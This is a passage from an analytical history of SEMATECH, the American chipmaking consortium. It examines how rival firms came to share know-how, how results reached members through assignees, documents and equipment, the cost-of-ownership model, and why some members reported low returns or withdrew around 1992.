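A safer subject doesn't by itself give people a reason to share what they know. Browning and colleagues' grounded theory study is the closest examination of how people in Austin came to contribute. They describe the causes of the early disorder and the growth of a "moral community," in which individuals and firms contributed to the industry without regard for immediate and specific payback. They also describe how structure emerged from changing practices and norms as the founders and others devised ways to foster cooperation.

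In this account, the norms grew out of what people did. Members had signed a participation agreement at the start, but a contract that can require companies to pay dues and lend engineers can hardly make an engineer mention something that would save a competitor three months. Browning and colleagues interpret the process through complexity theory, which concerns how order can arise from the interaction of many parts without anyone fully designing it.

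A firm in such a community forgoes "immediate and specific" returns but may still expect to benefit later, from the group as a whole. That arrangement suits technical know-how, which is hard to trade piece by piece because an engineer can't judge what a tip is worth before hearing it and has no need to pay for it afterward. When everyone contributes to a common stock, firms don't have to set a price for each tip.

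A case study like this one can show that rivals did come to contribute, which refutes the claim that they never will. Researchers on site can also record the order of events and how the participants understood them. They can't show what would have happened without the moral community, because there was no second SEMATECH to compare with. The members also shared a fear of Japanese competition, a large federal subsidy and a leader, Noyce, whom the whole industry admired. Any of these might have produced cooperation without a change in norms.

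The timing also makes the effect of the norms hard to isolate, because they developed in the same years that SEMATECH moved from process recipes to equipment, where companies had less to lose by talking. Engineers may have become more willing to share, or they may have been just as cautious but had less to hide. To separate the two, a researcher would have to follow one kind of information, such as the settings for a particular etching step, and see whether people disclosed more of it in 1992 than in 1988. A comparison with consortia that had similar projects and weaker norms would also help. Browning and Shetler's later book can't serve as independent confirmation, since both worked on the original study.

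### Making it safer to talk

SEMATECH protected its members partly through legal rules. Its by-laws prohibited it from considering how individual members developed, marketed or priced their products. The participation agreement set out how members should handle proprietary information and who held the rights to inventions.

Members also worried about what happened to SEMATECH's results after they left Austin. During 1989 the board reviewed each company's procedures for protecting its own and the consortium's technology. To explain the review, Mayer cites a news report headlined "SEMATECH Strain: Micron Hits TI-Hitachi Deal," which suggests that Micron feared leaks through Texas Instruments to Hitachi, TI's Japanese partner. The board generally found the procedures satisfactory, though most of its members were executives of the companies under review.

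Members used blind benchmarking to compare information that was risky to reveal. A company that discloses its yield, for example, helps its rivals estimate its costs. According to CSIS, members submitted about 50 measures of their performance, and SEMATECH circulated the figures without names, so each company could recognize only its own. One member found it was paying more for electricity than any other and used the figures to get a lower rate from its power company. Others learned that they were behind their competitors in manufacturing.

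A company could see from anonymous figures that its machines broke down more often than everyone else's, but it had to talk to other companies to learn what to do about it. SEMATECH set up a Manufacturing Methods Council to share good practices, with teams that studied particular machines. In one case, a member found that pumps used most of the power a certain machine consumed. The team worked out which pumps could idle and when, and the machine's manufacturer adjusted it. Members could discuss the problem openly because doing so revealed nothing about their chips.

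Chipmakers had traditionally kept suppliers at a distance, partly to protect their circuit designs. Vertical projects brought suppliers into the consortium, and the suppliers feared for their own secrets. An assignee who had studied one supplier's unfinished machine would return to a firm that also bought from that supplier's competitors. Ham and colleagues report that SEMATECH responded by holding most equipment projects at the suppliers' plants. This reduced the risk of leaks between suppliers and gave them immediate feedback on how their machines performed.

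Ownership of intellectual property was harder to settle. The suppliers' association called the issue an "insurmountable barrier" to starting development contracts in 1988, and SEMATECH had signed only three by the end of June 1989. It then began to negotiate rights case by case, according to who was paying and how strong the supplier was in its market. It closed five contracts in the next three months and nine in the three after that. Mayer thought this flexibility might have helped even more than the reorganization. Suppliers generally came to own the intellectual property from their projects, while members might get preferential rights to buy the equipment.

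Some tests took place in members' own fabs, which gave suppliers realistic results but again raised the problem of confidentiality. A machine's performance on a production line depends partly on the process around it, so a full report might reveal something about that process. Mayer described how members should share what they learned in their own plants as "a difficult question."

### Pet projects and the investment council

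Assignees could also contribute too eagerly. According to CSIS, they typically brought their companies' best practices, many of which SEMATECH adopted. Some also brought the pet projects described earlier. Best practices and pet projects were hard to tell apart, since an engineer who had spent years on a method at one company would naturally believe that the whole industry needed it. If SEMATECH accepted a project, federal money and other members' money would also help fund work that the engineer's company wanted done. CSIS, drawing on Browning and Shetler, adds that managers in different areas competed to control who was awarded contracts.

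SEMATECH created an investment council in its June 1989 reorganization to screen projects. The council's stated first priority was projects to prevent dangerous dependence on foreign suppliers for essential machines, which SEMATECH called "show stoppers." Next came projects that would give members important technology sooner, followed by risky projects with large potential returns that no company would attempt alone. An engineer with a favorite project now had to argue that it fit one of these categories.

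SEMATECH also began to keep a master list of current and proposed projects, which had 56 entries by early 1990. Each entry included the project's manager, its schedule, the goal it served and whether the council had approved it. The technical advisory board and the board of directors reviewed the list, and SEMATECH sent it to the member companies for comment. An engineer who proposed a project could therefore expect rivals to read the proposal and object if it seemed to favor the engineer's employer.

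Evidence that the system worked is indirect. GAO reported that active projects fell from about 60 in 1990 to 37 in 1992, with a target of about 20 for 1993. Managers may have been refusing weak proposals, but a general decision to concentrate on fewer projects would have had the same effect.

The council could more easily block one engineer's pet project than something several large members wanted, because the members controlled SEMATECH. T. J. Rodgers, the head of Cypress Semiconductor and a persistent critic of the consortium, accused it of awarding "kick-back contracts" that returned money to dues-paying companies. One of his examples was a joint project between Intel and Applied Materials, the largest American equipment maker. SEMATECH told the Los Angeles Times that 4 to 5 percent of its $160 million in equipment contracts had gone back to members, which comes to between $6 million and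 $8 million over several years.

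## How results travelled from Austin to the member firms

SEMATECH planned to put considerable effort into getting its results to member firms. Mayer compared the planned transfer operation, in size and function, to a company's marketing arm. Staff in Austin would work with a technology transfer manager at each member firm to find out what the firm needed. They would also run training sessions, build an online database, help firms after each transfer and evaluate how well the transfer had worked.

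SEMATECH had to get its results to 14 member firms, which made different products and differed in their ability to absorb the results, while keeping them from foreign competitors. A poster at its headquarters read "Loose Lips Sink Chips," and SEMATECH planned to encrypt its online data and limit proprietary information to employees who needed it.

### What each channel could carry

Assignees could pass on the widest range of knowledge, including tacit knowledge, but each knew only a few projects well. They could answer follow-up questions and tell the home firm which results suited its plants. Firms could consult them during their tours in Austin, and once back, assignees could also argue for methods they had worked on. CSIS credits the prestige of these senior engineers with making them effective advocates inside their companies.

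Through the advisory boards, senior technical managers learned which projects were under way, when results were due and what other members thought of them. They also received technical documents. A manager could use this information to decide whether a planned fab should wait for a new machine, but it was not detailed enough to show how to run the machine.

Visitors from member companies could see the work for themselves. In 1989 GAO reported an average of five a day. Over a working year that would come to about 1,250 visits, or roughly 90 per member. Two executives told GAO in 1991 that recent visits by their companies' senior managers had raised confidence in what SEMATECH could do for them. An engineer returning to one of those companies would probably have found it easier to get a new method approved.

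Workshops brought together specialists from many companies, so one presentation could reach all the members and attendees could compare problems. Some workshops were for user groups, people who ran the same type of machine. By the early 1990s, according to CSIS, SEMATECH was holding more than 200 meetings a year on chip manufacturing. Manufacturing staff from different chipmakers had no such forum before.

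Reports and videos worked well for exact information that a firm might not need for years, such as the required purity of a gas. SEMATECH could copy them cheaply for every member. They were less useful to an engineer whose problem the writer had not foreseen.

Finally, members could buy equipment that SEMATECH had helped to improve. Texas Instruments reported that a new wafer clamp on Applied Materials' tungsten-deposition machines had halved the defects on its wafers, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). A plant could get that benefit by installing the clamp, even if nobody there knew how the engineers had designed it.

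### How seven executives ranked the channels

For its 1991 review, GAO asked seven members of the Executive Technical Advisory Board which channel worked best. Five named "people-to-people interaction" through assignees. One named workshops and seminars, including user groups and studies of competitors. The seventh preferred reports that provided documentation.

The seven executives came from Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel, LSI Logic, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. GAO chose them partly because they were available, and executives who make time for such an interview may be more involved in the consortium than others. All seven also helped oversee SEMATECH, and any who had defended the loan of good engineers within their own firms had a reason to believe it was worthwhile.

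These motives would more easily explain a high rating for SEMATECH as a whole than a preference for one of its channels, since the executives also oversaw the workshops and reports. But sending people was the most expensive channel for the firms, so it was the one they most needed to justify. GAO did not report which executive gave which answer. If the two who preferred workshops and reports came from firms with few assignees, they may have named the channels their firms had to rely on.

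The answers also do not cover improved equipment. GAO had asked how SEMATECH shared technological data, and its list of methods, which ranged from assignees to videos, did not include machines. The five votes out of seven therefore suggest that executives valued contact with people more than meetings and documents, but they do not show that firms gained more from assignees than from buying better machines.

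### What the firms said they had adopted

All seven executives said SEMATECH's results had improved their companies' operations. Four said their companies had adopted the consortium's methods for evaluating and improving equipment, and they singled out equipment qualification, a standard procedure for showing what a machine can do. Engineers first used statistically designed experiments to find the machine's best settings, then ran it in a long "marathon" to see how it held up.

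Two executives named tools for controlling defects and managing yield, and two named the design and construction of fabs. One said his company had adopted almost all the machines in SEMATECH's equipment improvement program because it already owned and ran nearly all of those types. The executives also mentioned a computer system for modelling a factory, a set of production measures, a system that injected ozone into a fab's purified water to control bacteria, and the AutoStep, a lithography machine from the American manufacturer GCA.

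Almost everything on this list is a machine, a piece of software or a procedure that someone could write down, which seems at odds with the executives' preference for assignees. Engineers who had used a method in Austin may have persuaded their companies to adopt it and helped colleagues with the parts that the manual left out. Or the companies may have adopted the same technologies without them, and the executives credited the people they knew. GAO's interviews do not show which explanation is right, because the executives named the technologies and the best channel in answer to separate questions, and nobody matched each technology to the way it had arrived.

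Three better-documented transfers make it easier to see what people added.

### The clean-room package

SEMATECH transferred its fab design in November 1988 mainly through documents, supported by a three-day workshop and 194 written answers. According to GAO, most of the questions concerned construction costs, equipment specifications, and safety and environmental matters. Such questions can be answered in writing. Participants complained that they had not received the printed material beforehand, which would have helped them prepare better questions.

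The members were unusually well placed to use such a package. They had built fabs before, so their engineers could read the drawings and spot what was new. Many had also contributed to the design. Three assignees experienced in building fabs had planned the facility and held more than 20 workshops with member companies, equipment makers and materials suppliers.

People had also begun to spread the design before the package was ready. Mayer reports that IBM engineers had studied the Austin fab while designing their own plant, and that assignees who had helped build the Austin fab had taken practical knowledge back to their firms. Most of the information travelled on paper, but because people carried some of it, the case does not clearly show how well documents alone could have transferred the design.

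The documents could not transfer everything that made the project a success. A member could copy the air-handling system from a blueprint, but it would have to find its own construction crews. SEMATECH finished construction in 32 weeks, while a similar facility typically took two years, and its former director of facilities gave much of the credit to the contractors. Mayer adds that the builders were converting an existing warehouse, and that crews worked two ten-hour shifts a day, seven days a week, at a time when Austin's construction market was slack.

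SEMATECH officials counted six members that were planning to replicate the technology but had not necessarily done so. The 1991 interviews partially check that count, since two of the seven executives said their companies had used SEMATECH's design and construction technologies in new fabs. If six of the 14 members had done so by then, a group of seven would have included three on average. The two figures are compatible, especially since companies build fabs only every few years.

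That long interval also limited the package's value. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had already approved the plans for its new fab in Maryland by the time the documents came out. It got only some indirect benefit through its construction contractor, National Semiconductor, a SEMATECH member.

### A formula for comparing machines

SEMATECH's cost-of-ownership model spread further than any of its other methods for which there are figures. It dealt with a common mistake in buying equipment. A machine with a low price can be expensive to own if it often breaks down or ruins wafers, so a buyer needs to compare the full cost of each good wafer. WWK's *Applied Co$t Modeling* (2001), a newsletter from a company that sold software for the purpose, gives the basic formula, which in simplified notation is:

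**Cost per good wafer = (F + V + S) ÷ (L × T × Y × U)**

The top line adds up the costs over the machine's life. F is the fixed cost of buying and installing it. V is the variable cost of running it, including labor, maintenance and supplies. S is the cost of the wafers it ruins. The bottom line gives the number of good wafers. L is the machine's life in hours, T is its throughput in wafers per hour, Y is the share of wafers that come through undamaged, and U is its utilization, the share of time it spends processing wafers.

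Suppose a chipmaker is choosing between two machines for the same step. Each will last five years, or 43,800 hours, and run half that time at 40 wafers an hour, processing 876,000 wafers in total. Machine A costs $2 million and ruins 1 percent of them. Machine B costs $3 million and ruins 0.4 percent. By the time a wafer reaches this step, the chipmaker has spent $500 on it.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
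|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | $2,000,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Variable cost over five years | $1,500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Wafers ruined | 8,760 | 3,504 |
| Cost of ruined wafers | $4,380,000 | $1,752,000 |
| Total cost | $7,880,000 | $6,252,000 |
| Good wafers | 867,240 | 872,496 |
| Cost per good wafer | $9.09 | $7.17 |

Machine B costs 50 percent more to buy than Machine A, but almost $2 less per wafer overall. The wafers that Machine A ruins cost more than buying and running the machine. Texas Instruments told GAO that in real calculations, defective wafers often cost far more than the purchase price and operating expenses.

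If a second chipmaker has spent only $100 on each wafer by this step, its cost per good wafer is $5.05 with Machine A and $5.56 with Machine B, so it should buy Machine A. The two companies can use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions without telling each other what their wafers cost.

This helps explain why rivals could share the model so easily. In *Management accounting and R&D cooperation*, Wouters and Sandholzer used documents and the accounts of 17 experts to study the later industry standards for these calculations. They found that companies could insert private data, change the assumptions about the factory, or use only parts of the standard, and still understand one another's results.

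Such flexibility requires companies to agree on what the terms mean. One company might count a machine as in use while engineers run experiments on it, and another might not. A standard from SEMI, the equipment suppliers' trade association, therefore divides a machine's time into six states, including production, standby, engineering and two kinds of downtime. SEMI's guide to cost of ownership also supplies default values, such as the cost of factory space, for companies that lack their own figures.

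Software and written definitions spread the cost-of-ownership model, but an assignee may have brought the idea to Austin. Coskun, Hacihabiboglu and colleagues (1997), in *Cost of Ownership Model for the Laser Memory Yield Enhancement System*, say that SEMATECH began developing the model in 1990 from the ideas of Dean Toombs, an assignee from Intel. This is modest evidence, because it comes from a student project at Portland State University written several years after the event. Purdue University's *Mr. H. Dean Toombs* confirms that he had been a manager at Intel since 1982. Coskun and colleagues also describe a program that Intel later built on SEMATECH's model to compare changes to equipment. If their account is right, Toombs brought the idea from Intel, and Intel later used the resulting method, which it shared with its competitors and suppliers.

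By mid-1992 at least 8 of the 13 members that answered GAO's questions had adopted the model, and more than 100 suppliers had asked for the software. Suppliers could use it to see whether customers would gain more from a lower price or from fewer ruined wafers. GAO also reported savings that were estimated with the model rather than taken from company accounts. Improvements to a tungsten deposition machine from Genus saved an estimated $2 million or more per machine per year, assuming the machine was fully used, and those to an Applied Materials etching machine saved an estimated $180,000.

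Adopting the software did not guarantee good decisions. Coskun and colleagues note that SEMI had trained 2,000 people in the method, and that its program needed a great deal of information about the equipment and the process. A firm that did not already record breakdowns and ruined wafers would have had little to enter.

### The GCA stepper

The XLS was a lithography stepper that GCA, a subsidiary of General Signal, developed with SEMATECH's support. By 1991, Japanese companies controlled more than 80 percent of the world market for such machines. Lithography was SEMATECH's largest research effort, at $145 million between 1988 and 1992.

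In early 1991 GAO found that the XLS project was behind schedule and the machine still had lens problems. Three of the seven executives feared that GCA would miss its chance to sell the new generation of machines. Three others thought the project had at least given GCA some chance of recovery, where before it had none. By July 1992 the machine had reached customers. Digital Equipment planned to use it in a new fab, and at least two other members had bought a more advanced version to develop finer circuits.

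The NSA and the Naval Command, Control and Ocean Surveillance Center were among the first organizations to receive the XLS. The Defense Department was not a formal member of SEMATECH, but it shared access to the technology, and both organizations had sent assignees to the XLS development project. In 1992 GAO reported that these assignees were overseeing lithography at their own organizations, using the XLS. The Navy center also planned to adopt SEMATECH's process for the machine and its method of qualifying new equipment, which would substantially reduce the time and cost of bringing the XLS into production.

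This is the clearest evidence of transfer by a person because the same people learned about the XLS while GCA and SEMATECH were still solving its problems and then took charge of it in their own organizations. They would have known things about its faults that a manual for the finished product would probably omit. They also had the authority to use what they knew, unlike an engineer who returned to an unrelated job.

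The other two transfers show no such connection. Members learned about the fab from documents, a workshop, visits and returning engineers, all at about the same time. Any firm could request the cost-of-ownership software, whether or not it had someone in Austin. The NSA used different channels for different needs. Between September 1987 and May 1991, SEMATECH sent it 35 technical transfer reports on subjects such as installing equipment, gas specifications and monitoring vibration. For a new and troublesome stepper, the NSA had someone who had worked on the machine's development.

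The evidence still has gaps. GAO relied on written answers, and DARPA, which oversaw the federal grant, had reason to point to benefits for the military. The savings at the Navy center were a forecast. The two organizations may have sent people to the project because they already planned to buy the XLS. The assignments would then explain how well they used the machine, but not why they had it. Neither organization sold chips in competition with SEMATECH's members. Similar transfers may have happened at Digital Equipment and the other buyers, but GAO did not say who ran their machines.

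General Signal closed GCA in 1993. CSIS puts SEMATECH's investment in the company at $75 million and calls it perhaps the consortium's biggest failure. The closure also made what the assignees had learned less valuable. General lithography skills would carry over to another company's stepper, but detailed knowledge of the XLS was useful only as long as its owners could keep it running. Those owners may have depended on that knowledge more than before, because they could no longer call the manufacturer.

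### Firms that sent few people or none

A firm did not need an assignee to buy an improved machine, which was particularly useful to members with only two or three people in Austin.

SEMATECH's members also influenced what the suppliers built. Silicon Valley Group, another equipment maker, had tried to develop 28 subsystems at once for a machine that coats wafers with light-sensitive film, because several chipmakers had asked for custom changes. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests, and the first ten subsystems became the standard version, so a small chipmaker could buy a machine that reflected the experience of several larger chipmakers. GAO reported that this approach cut development time by nine months.

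At first, SEMATECH's contracts gave members the exclusive right to buy new or improved equipment for one year. Suppliers needed more customers than the members, and in 1991 SEMATECH reduced this to the right to order and receive the equipment first. After that change, suppliers could sell equipment to anyone as soon as it was ready, including nonmembers and the members' Japanese competitors.

Some improvement seems to have reached customers in general. When VLSI Research, a market research firm, surveyed the equipment industry's customers in 1990, downtime had fallen to sixth place among their complaints after leading the list for 15 years. The firm credited SEMATECH with changing the industry, though suppliers facing strong Japanese competition had their own reasons to make machines more reliable.

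The ten nonmember chipmakers that GAO interviewed for its September 1992 report had generally gained little or nothing from SEMATECH's research. Many of the advanced machines were only just coming onto the market, and even a member might have to build a new fab before it could install them. The interviews were therefore too early to show how much nonmembers would eventually gain.

Buyers also had to find out whether an improved machine would work in their own plants. One executive interviewed in 1991 said his company had postponed choosing a key machine for three of its fabs so it could evaluate an American model that SEMATECH had helped improve.

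## Why some member firms took in less than others

In early 1992, while Congress was deciding whether to keep funding SEMATECH, GAO sent written questions to the consortium's 14 original members. Among other things, GAO asked each company how it judged its overall return from taking part.

| Answer | Companies |
|---|---|
| Breaking even or getting back more than they contributed | Advanced Micro Devices, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, National Semiconductor, NCR |
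| Broke even or gained on an annual basis for the first time in 1991 | AT&T, Texas Instruments |
| Had not received the returns they expected when they joined | Harris, LSI Logic |
| Gave examples of benefits but no overall answer | Digital Equipment, Intel, Rockwell |
| Did not reply | Micron |

Few of the companies gave figures in their answers. NCR said that SEMATECH's programs had brought new technology into its manufacturing 9 to 12 months sooner. Advanced Micro Devices forecast that it would get back twice what it paid in future dues, and called this estimate conservative. The forecast rested partly on a program to design the factory of the future, which was still under way. AT&T and Texas Instruments had made a loss on their membership in every year before 1991, and one good year may not have made up for those losses.

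The members also had a reason to sound satisfied, since they wanted the federal money to continue. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1991 that even executives who privately thought SEMATECH poor value were reluctant to criticize it in public. The complaints from Harris and LSI Logic are therefore more believable than the praise from the others. GAO also asked whether members would pay more if the federal government cut its share from $100 million to $80 million a year. Ten of the 12 remaining members were unwilling, including at least four of the six that had reported breaking even or better. A company can be content with what it gets and still doubt that a larger payment would bring as good a return, but the refusals suggest that these firms did not consider SEMATECH a bargain.

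Harris and LSI Logic had been led to expect a great deal, and they judged their returns against those expectations. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) described a plan for the Austin fab to produce 0.35-micron chips at high yield by 1993, six to twelve months ahead of the leading foreign chipmakers. By mid-1992, SEMATECH and several members told GAO that American equipment would only match Japan's by the end of the year.

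### Three departures

LSI Logic and Micron left SEMATECH in 1992. According to Benzmiller, whose account draws on Browning and Shetler's history, both companies said their technology agendas had diverged from SEMATECH's. They had made their intention to leave known by the fall of 1990, less than two years after SEMATECH shifted its focus from process work to suppliers, and they left as soon as its charter allowed.

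Between October 1990 and March 1991, GAO interviewed seven executives, including LSI Logic's member of the Executive Technical Advisory Board. All seven said they were generally satisfied with SEMATECH's choice of projects and that its results had improved their companies' operations. Yet LSI Logic was already moving toward leaving the consortium. Perhaps its executive was being polite, or perhaps the improvements were real but worth less than the dues. Either way, a technical manager's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether the company thought its membership was worthwhile.

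Harris was still a member in July 1992. Flamm and Wang count three withdrawals that year, "for a variety of reasons", so Harris probably left in the second half of the year. Its complaint to GAO is the closest thing to a public explanation for its departure.

### Projects the firm had not joined for

Harris and LSI Logic told GAO they were disappointed by SEMATECH's change of strategy in 1989. They had been more interested in its original aim of raising yields and cutting costs through better manufacturing methods than in helping suppliers develop the next generation of equipment. With the change, SEMATECH reduced funding for methods and processes. It also dropped the testing, assembly and packaging of finished chips, as GAO reported in September 1992.

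The way SEMATECH chose its projects made it likely that some members would get little help with their main problems. In the early procedure Benzmiller describes, each member submitted its ten highest priorities, and SEMATECH adopted those that appeared on many lists. Suppose a company ranks a method for tracing defects first and a new etching machine tenth. If every other member also lists the etching machine and nobody else lists the method, SEMATECH works on the machine, and the company gets help with its tenth priority instead of its first. Large chipmakers with similar fabs would tend to submit similar lists, so the procedure favored them even though every company had one vote on the board of directors, whatever its size.

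Benzmiller also distinguishes the members by how early they adopted new equipment. IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments usually paid to get new machines working. LSI Logic, Micron and NCR adapted machines after the larger firms had removed most of the faults. Harris and Rockwell made specialized chips and adopted new technology late. An early look at an unfinished machine is of little use to a company that won't buy one for several years. From 1991 such a company could do without membership, because suppliers could sell improved machines to anyone once members had placed their orders. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned that nonmembers could become free riders. Membership could help a late adopter mainly through SEMATECH's work on methods, which the consortium had cut back.

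This reasoning doesn't explain every case. Rockwell was in much the same position as Harris but stayed in SEMATECH, and NCR was among the firms that reported gains.

Micron's later conduct fits the pattern better. Reason's *DRAM Scam*, a hostile 1992 article by a lawyer who represented foreign clients in trade cases, noted that by 1986 Micron and Texas Instruments were the only American-owned companies still making DRAMs for sale. Memory chips compete mainly on cost, so memory makers have good reason to care about yield. When Micron returned to SEMATECH in 2007, it joined only the manufacturing program, whose goals a spokesperson told Semiconductor Digest (2007) were "better aligned for our business needs". The program covered fab efficiency, more productive equipment and performance comparisons, which is close to what Harris and LSI Logic had wanted 20 years earlier. However, a choice made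 in 2007 is only weak evidence about a decision made around 1990.

Large members could also find that SEMATECH was working on the wrong things. According to Tech Monitor, Motorola gave the required two years' notice in 1998 that it would leave unless SEMATECH brought its research priorities closer to Motorola's. Motorola was then paying $20 million a year and had 20 people in Austin, so it could reasonably hope that the threat would work. LSI Logic and Micron could have had little hope that a similar threat would work in 1990.

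The change of program may still have been right for the industry as a whole, even though it abandoned the work for which some members had joined. Grindley and colleagues judged that the new objectives, though more modest than the old, had "produced significant tangible results".

Poor fit has the most direct support of the possible reasons for low returns, because the companies themselves gave it. It may not be the real reason, though, since a company that had made little use of the results, or simply wanted to save the money, would also cite diverging agendas.

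### Waiting for the next fab

A company may want a new machine but lack the space for it. One member told GAO in 1992 that it would not use some of the newest technology until it expanded its existing fabs or built new ones.

How long a company waited to install new equipment depended partly on how many fabs it had. An industry executive quoted by Ham and colleagues recalled that a fab in the mid-1980s was expected to last nearly ten years. A company with ten fabs of different ages would replace about one a year, and could install new equipment almost as soon as it was ready. A company with a single fab would replace it about once a decade, so it would have had only about an even chance of building a new one during SEMATECH's first five years.

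Delays in Austin made that opportunity easier to miss. GAO reported in 1991 that, by the members' own assessment, 17 of SEMATECH's 57 active projects in late 1990 were two to five and a half months behind schedule. Ten of the 17 were among the 23 that the technical advisory board had rated high priority. A company equipping a new fab to a fixed date can't leave a space on the line empty for five months, and once it has bought a competing machine, it may keep it for years.

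Motorola's timing was good because it was equipping a new fab, MOS-11, just as the improved American machines became available. The company had originally expected to buy most of the equipment abroad, but almost 80 percent of it was to be American.

Timing explains the experience of AT&T and Texas Instruments well, since their returns turned positive in the fourth year, when results were beginning to arrive. One executive had told GAO that his company would start to use the results of many projects later in 1991. Timing explains the departures of other companies less well, because most projects were due to finish in late 1991 and 1992, and a member whose only problem was the wait had reason to stay a little longer. Harris and LSI Logic also complained about the kind of work SEMATECH was doing, and a new fab would not have changed that work.

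### Dues and engineers

Small companies could pay proportionately more for membership because of the $1 million minimum. The market research firm Dataquest found that chipmakers generally spent about 10 percent of their sales on research and development, so dues at the standard rate of 1 percent of sales would equal a tenth of a typical research budget. A company with chip sales of $50 million would pay the minimum, a fifth of its research budget, while one with sales of $3 billion would pay the $15 million maximum, a twentieth of its budget.

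The minimum probably did not drive any firm out, though. Harris was the Defense Department's largest supplier of integrated circuits in 1991, with estimated sales to the department of $240 million, according to figures that GAO published. That put Harris well above the $100 million in sales at which the minimum stopped applying, so it would have paid the same rate as most other members.

LSI Logic and Micron are harder to classify. Benzmiller calls them the smallest members and says each paid $1 million a year. But LSI Logic's defense sales alone were an estimated $70 million in 1991, so it too should have been paying more than the minimum unless defense made up at least 70 percent of its chip business. Micron was small then but had grown by 1995, when Ham and colleagues rank it 15th in the world, just above a company with chip sales of $2.6 billion.

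Having few engineers to spare probably handicapped a member firm more than the dues did. To choose among SEMATECH's results, a company needed people in-house to study them. In 1990, when SEMATECH asked for comments on its 57 projects, one member's staff read the descriptions closely enough to judge 36 projects adequately defined and 15 in need of better definition, leaving only 6 unrated.

Getting a new machine to work took far more labor. One American chipmaker told Ham and colleagues that it had supplied nearly 40 percent of the more than 14,000 engineering hours spent on a recent project to modify a piece of equipment. Its share was at least 5,500 hours, or about three engineers working for a year, and the project failed. A large chipmaker can absorb such a loss, but a small one might have only three people who understand that type of machine, and it would need them to keep the existing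 line running.

GAO did not report how many assignees each company sent, so its reports can't be used to test whether firms with more people in Austin reported better returns. NCR's experience does show that a smaller member could do well, and the experiences of AT&T and Texas Instruments show that a large member could wait years for a return.

### Whether anyone at home could act

In the answers that GAO published, no company blamed a poor return on weak receptivity, meaning that nobody at the member firm had the authority or the motive to change the production line. Companies rarely admit this, so its absence from the answers proves little, but the evidence for weak receptivity has to be indirect.

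Part of the reason lay with SEMATECH itself, in Austin. Bill George, the chief operating officer from 1991, recalled that when he asked what SEMATECH produced, people told him how many reports it had published, meetings it had held and documents it had sent to members. Benzmiller writes that SEMATECH had until then made "an unfounded assumption" that members would use its results as their assignees went home.

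William Spencer, the chief executive, set a harder test, counting a transfer as successful only when a member had installed the technology in its own fab, calibrated it and tested it there. He also changed how members chose projects. Companies had previously submitted their priorities in a sanitized form to avoid revealing their plans to rivals, and it was hard to tell who had asked for what. Now each company had to say which projects it had voted for, what it expected from them and what resources it would commit, from planning to execution.

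Spencer probably wouldn't have needed these rules if members had been using the results reliably. Under the old system, SEMATECH could complete a project that no company had said it wanted, and no manager at a member firm would have had to explain why the firm didn't use the results. But the rules were also a response to complaints that the consortium was doing the wrong work, so they don't show how much of the problem lay inside the firms.

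Comparing individual firms gives limited support to the idea that companies that looked after their returning assignees gained more. Advanced Micro Devices was the only member reported to have handled its returners badly, yet it was one of the six companies at break-even or better. SEMATECH's managers said that AT&T and Texas Instruments had reintegrated their people successfully, but neither had a positive year until 1991. IBM and Motorola had good reports on both counts, so only two of the five companies with both kinds of evidence fit the idea. The reports on returners date from 1990, however, when few people had come home, and Advanced Micro Devices may have learned from the embarrassment.

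SEMATECH's attempt to rescue GCA, the struggling stepper maker, provides another test of members' receptivity. In 1989 it offered them an improved GCA stepper on attractive terms, in some cases free. Only Motorola, National Semiconductor, Harris and Micron accepted. The other ten companies' refusals don't necessarily show a lack of receptivity, because even a free stepper is expensive if it spoils wafers or stops the line, and GCA had already lost most of its customers to Japanese competitors. Harris and Micron, two of the four companies that tried the machine, were also among the three that left SEMATECH. They had evidently been willing to experiment in their own fabs, so a general resistance to outside technology is not a convincing explanation of their departure.

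Managers who hold back may also be right. Ham and colleagues describe how Intel and IBM each led the industry's move to a larger wafer size. Intel's first fab for the larger wafers reached full production two years later than the company had expected, and IBM had similar trouble making its new machines reliable. People at both companies said going first had cost more than early access was worth. A plant manager who had watched this and then declined an unproven machine from Austin would seem unreceptive to the returning engineer who recommended it, but the manager could have had the better judgment.

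### What the successful transfers had in common

Developing a result on a member's own production line was the most direct way to get it into use. SEMATECH sometimes bought a new machine and installed it in a member's fab. The company used it for free in return for evaluating it, and could buy it at a discount afterward. By then the machine was already in place, and the company's engineers had learned to run it with their own process.

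Reason described several of these arrangements, relying on court documents that SEMATECH critic T. J. Rodgers had seen as an expert witness. Intel received an etching machine worth $1.5 million, $700,000 toward installing it, and $1.2 million for evaluating it. This totaled 23 percent of Intel's yearly dues. National Semiconductor received a deposition machine worth about $2 million and a furnace worth more than $400,000. In the largest project, SEMATECH placed 14 GCA steppers, at about $2 million each, with four members, presumably the four that had accepted its offer.

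Rodgers objected that members were getting back part of their dues in equipment they might have bought anyway. The arrangement could still be a good way to transfer technology, but it makes the returns that members reported harder to interpret. Motorola and National Semiconductor both hosted machines and reported breaking even or better. Some of their gain may have come from the value of the equipment rather than from how well they absorbed what SEMATECH had learned.

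Working on site had the same advantage for software used to run fabs. Three members told GAO they were dissatisfied with SEMATECH's first efforts in computer-integrated manufacturing, which included a guide to its concepts published in 1990. One of the three had a higher opinion of a later program, in which SEMATECH helped suppliers make their software compatible and built it into complete control systems at two members' sites.

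The Navy's chip facility, which had sent people to Austin, adopted SEMATECH's process for reactive ion etching, a method that removes material with an electrically charged gas. DARPA reported that this saved the facility considerable development time and that it quickly fitted the process into its production. The facility had engineers who knew SEMATECH's work and a production line on which to use it.

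An engineer could recommend a machine, but sharing the company's plans with a supplier it had always kept at a distance needed a decision from higher up. GAO considered the commitment of senior executives critical to members' willingness to change their relationships with suppliers. Five of the seven executives interviewed for its 1991 review said their companies had taken steps to do so because of SEMATECH. One said his company had also cut the number of foreign firms on its list of preferred suppliers for two types of equipment. Senior managers' visits to Austin probably helped, since a manager who had seen the work was better placed to overrule a doubtful purchasing department.

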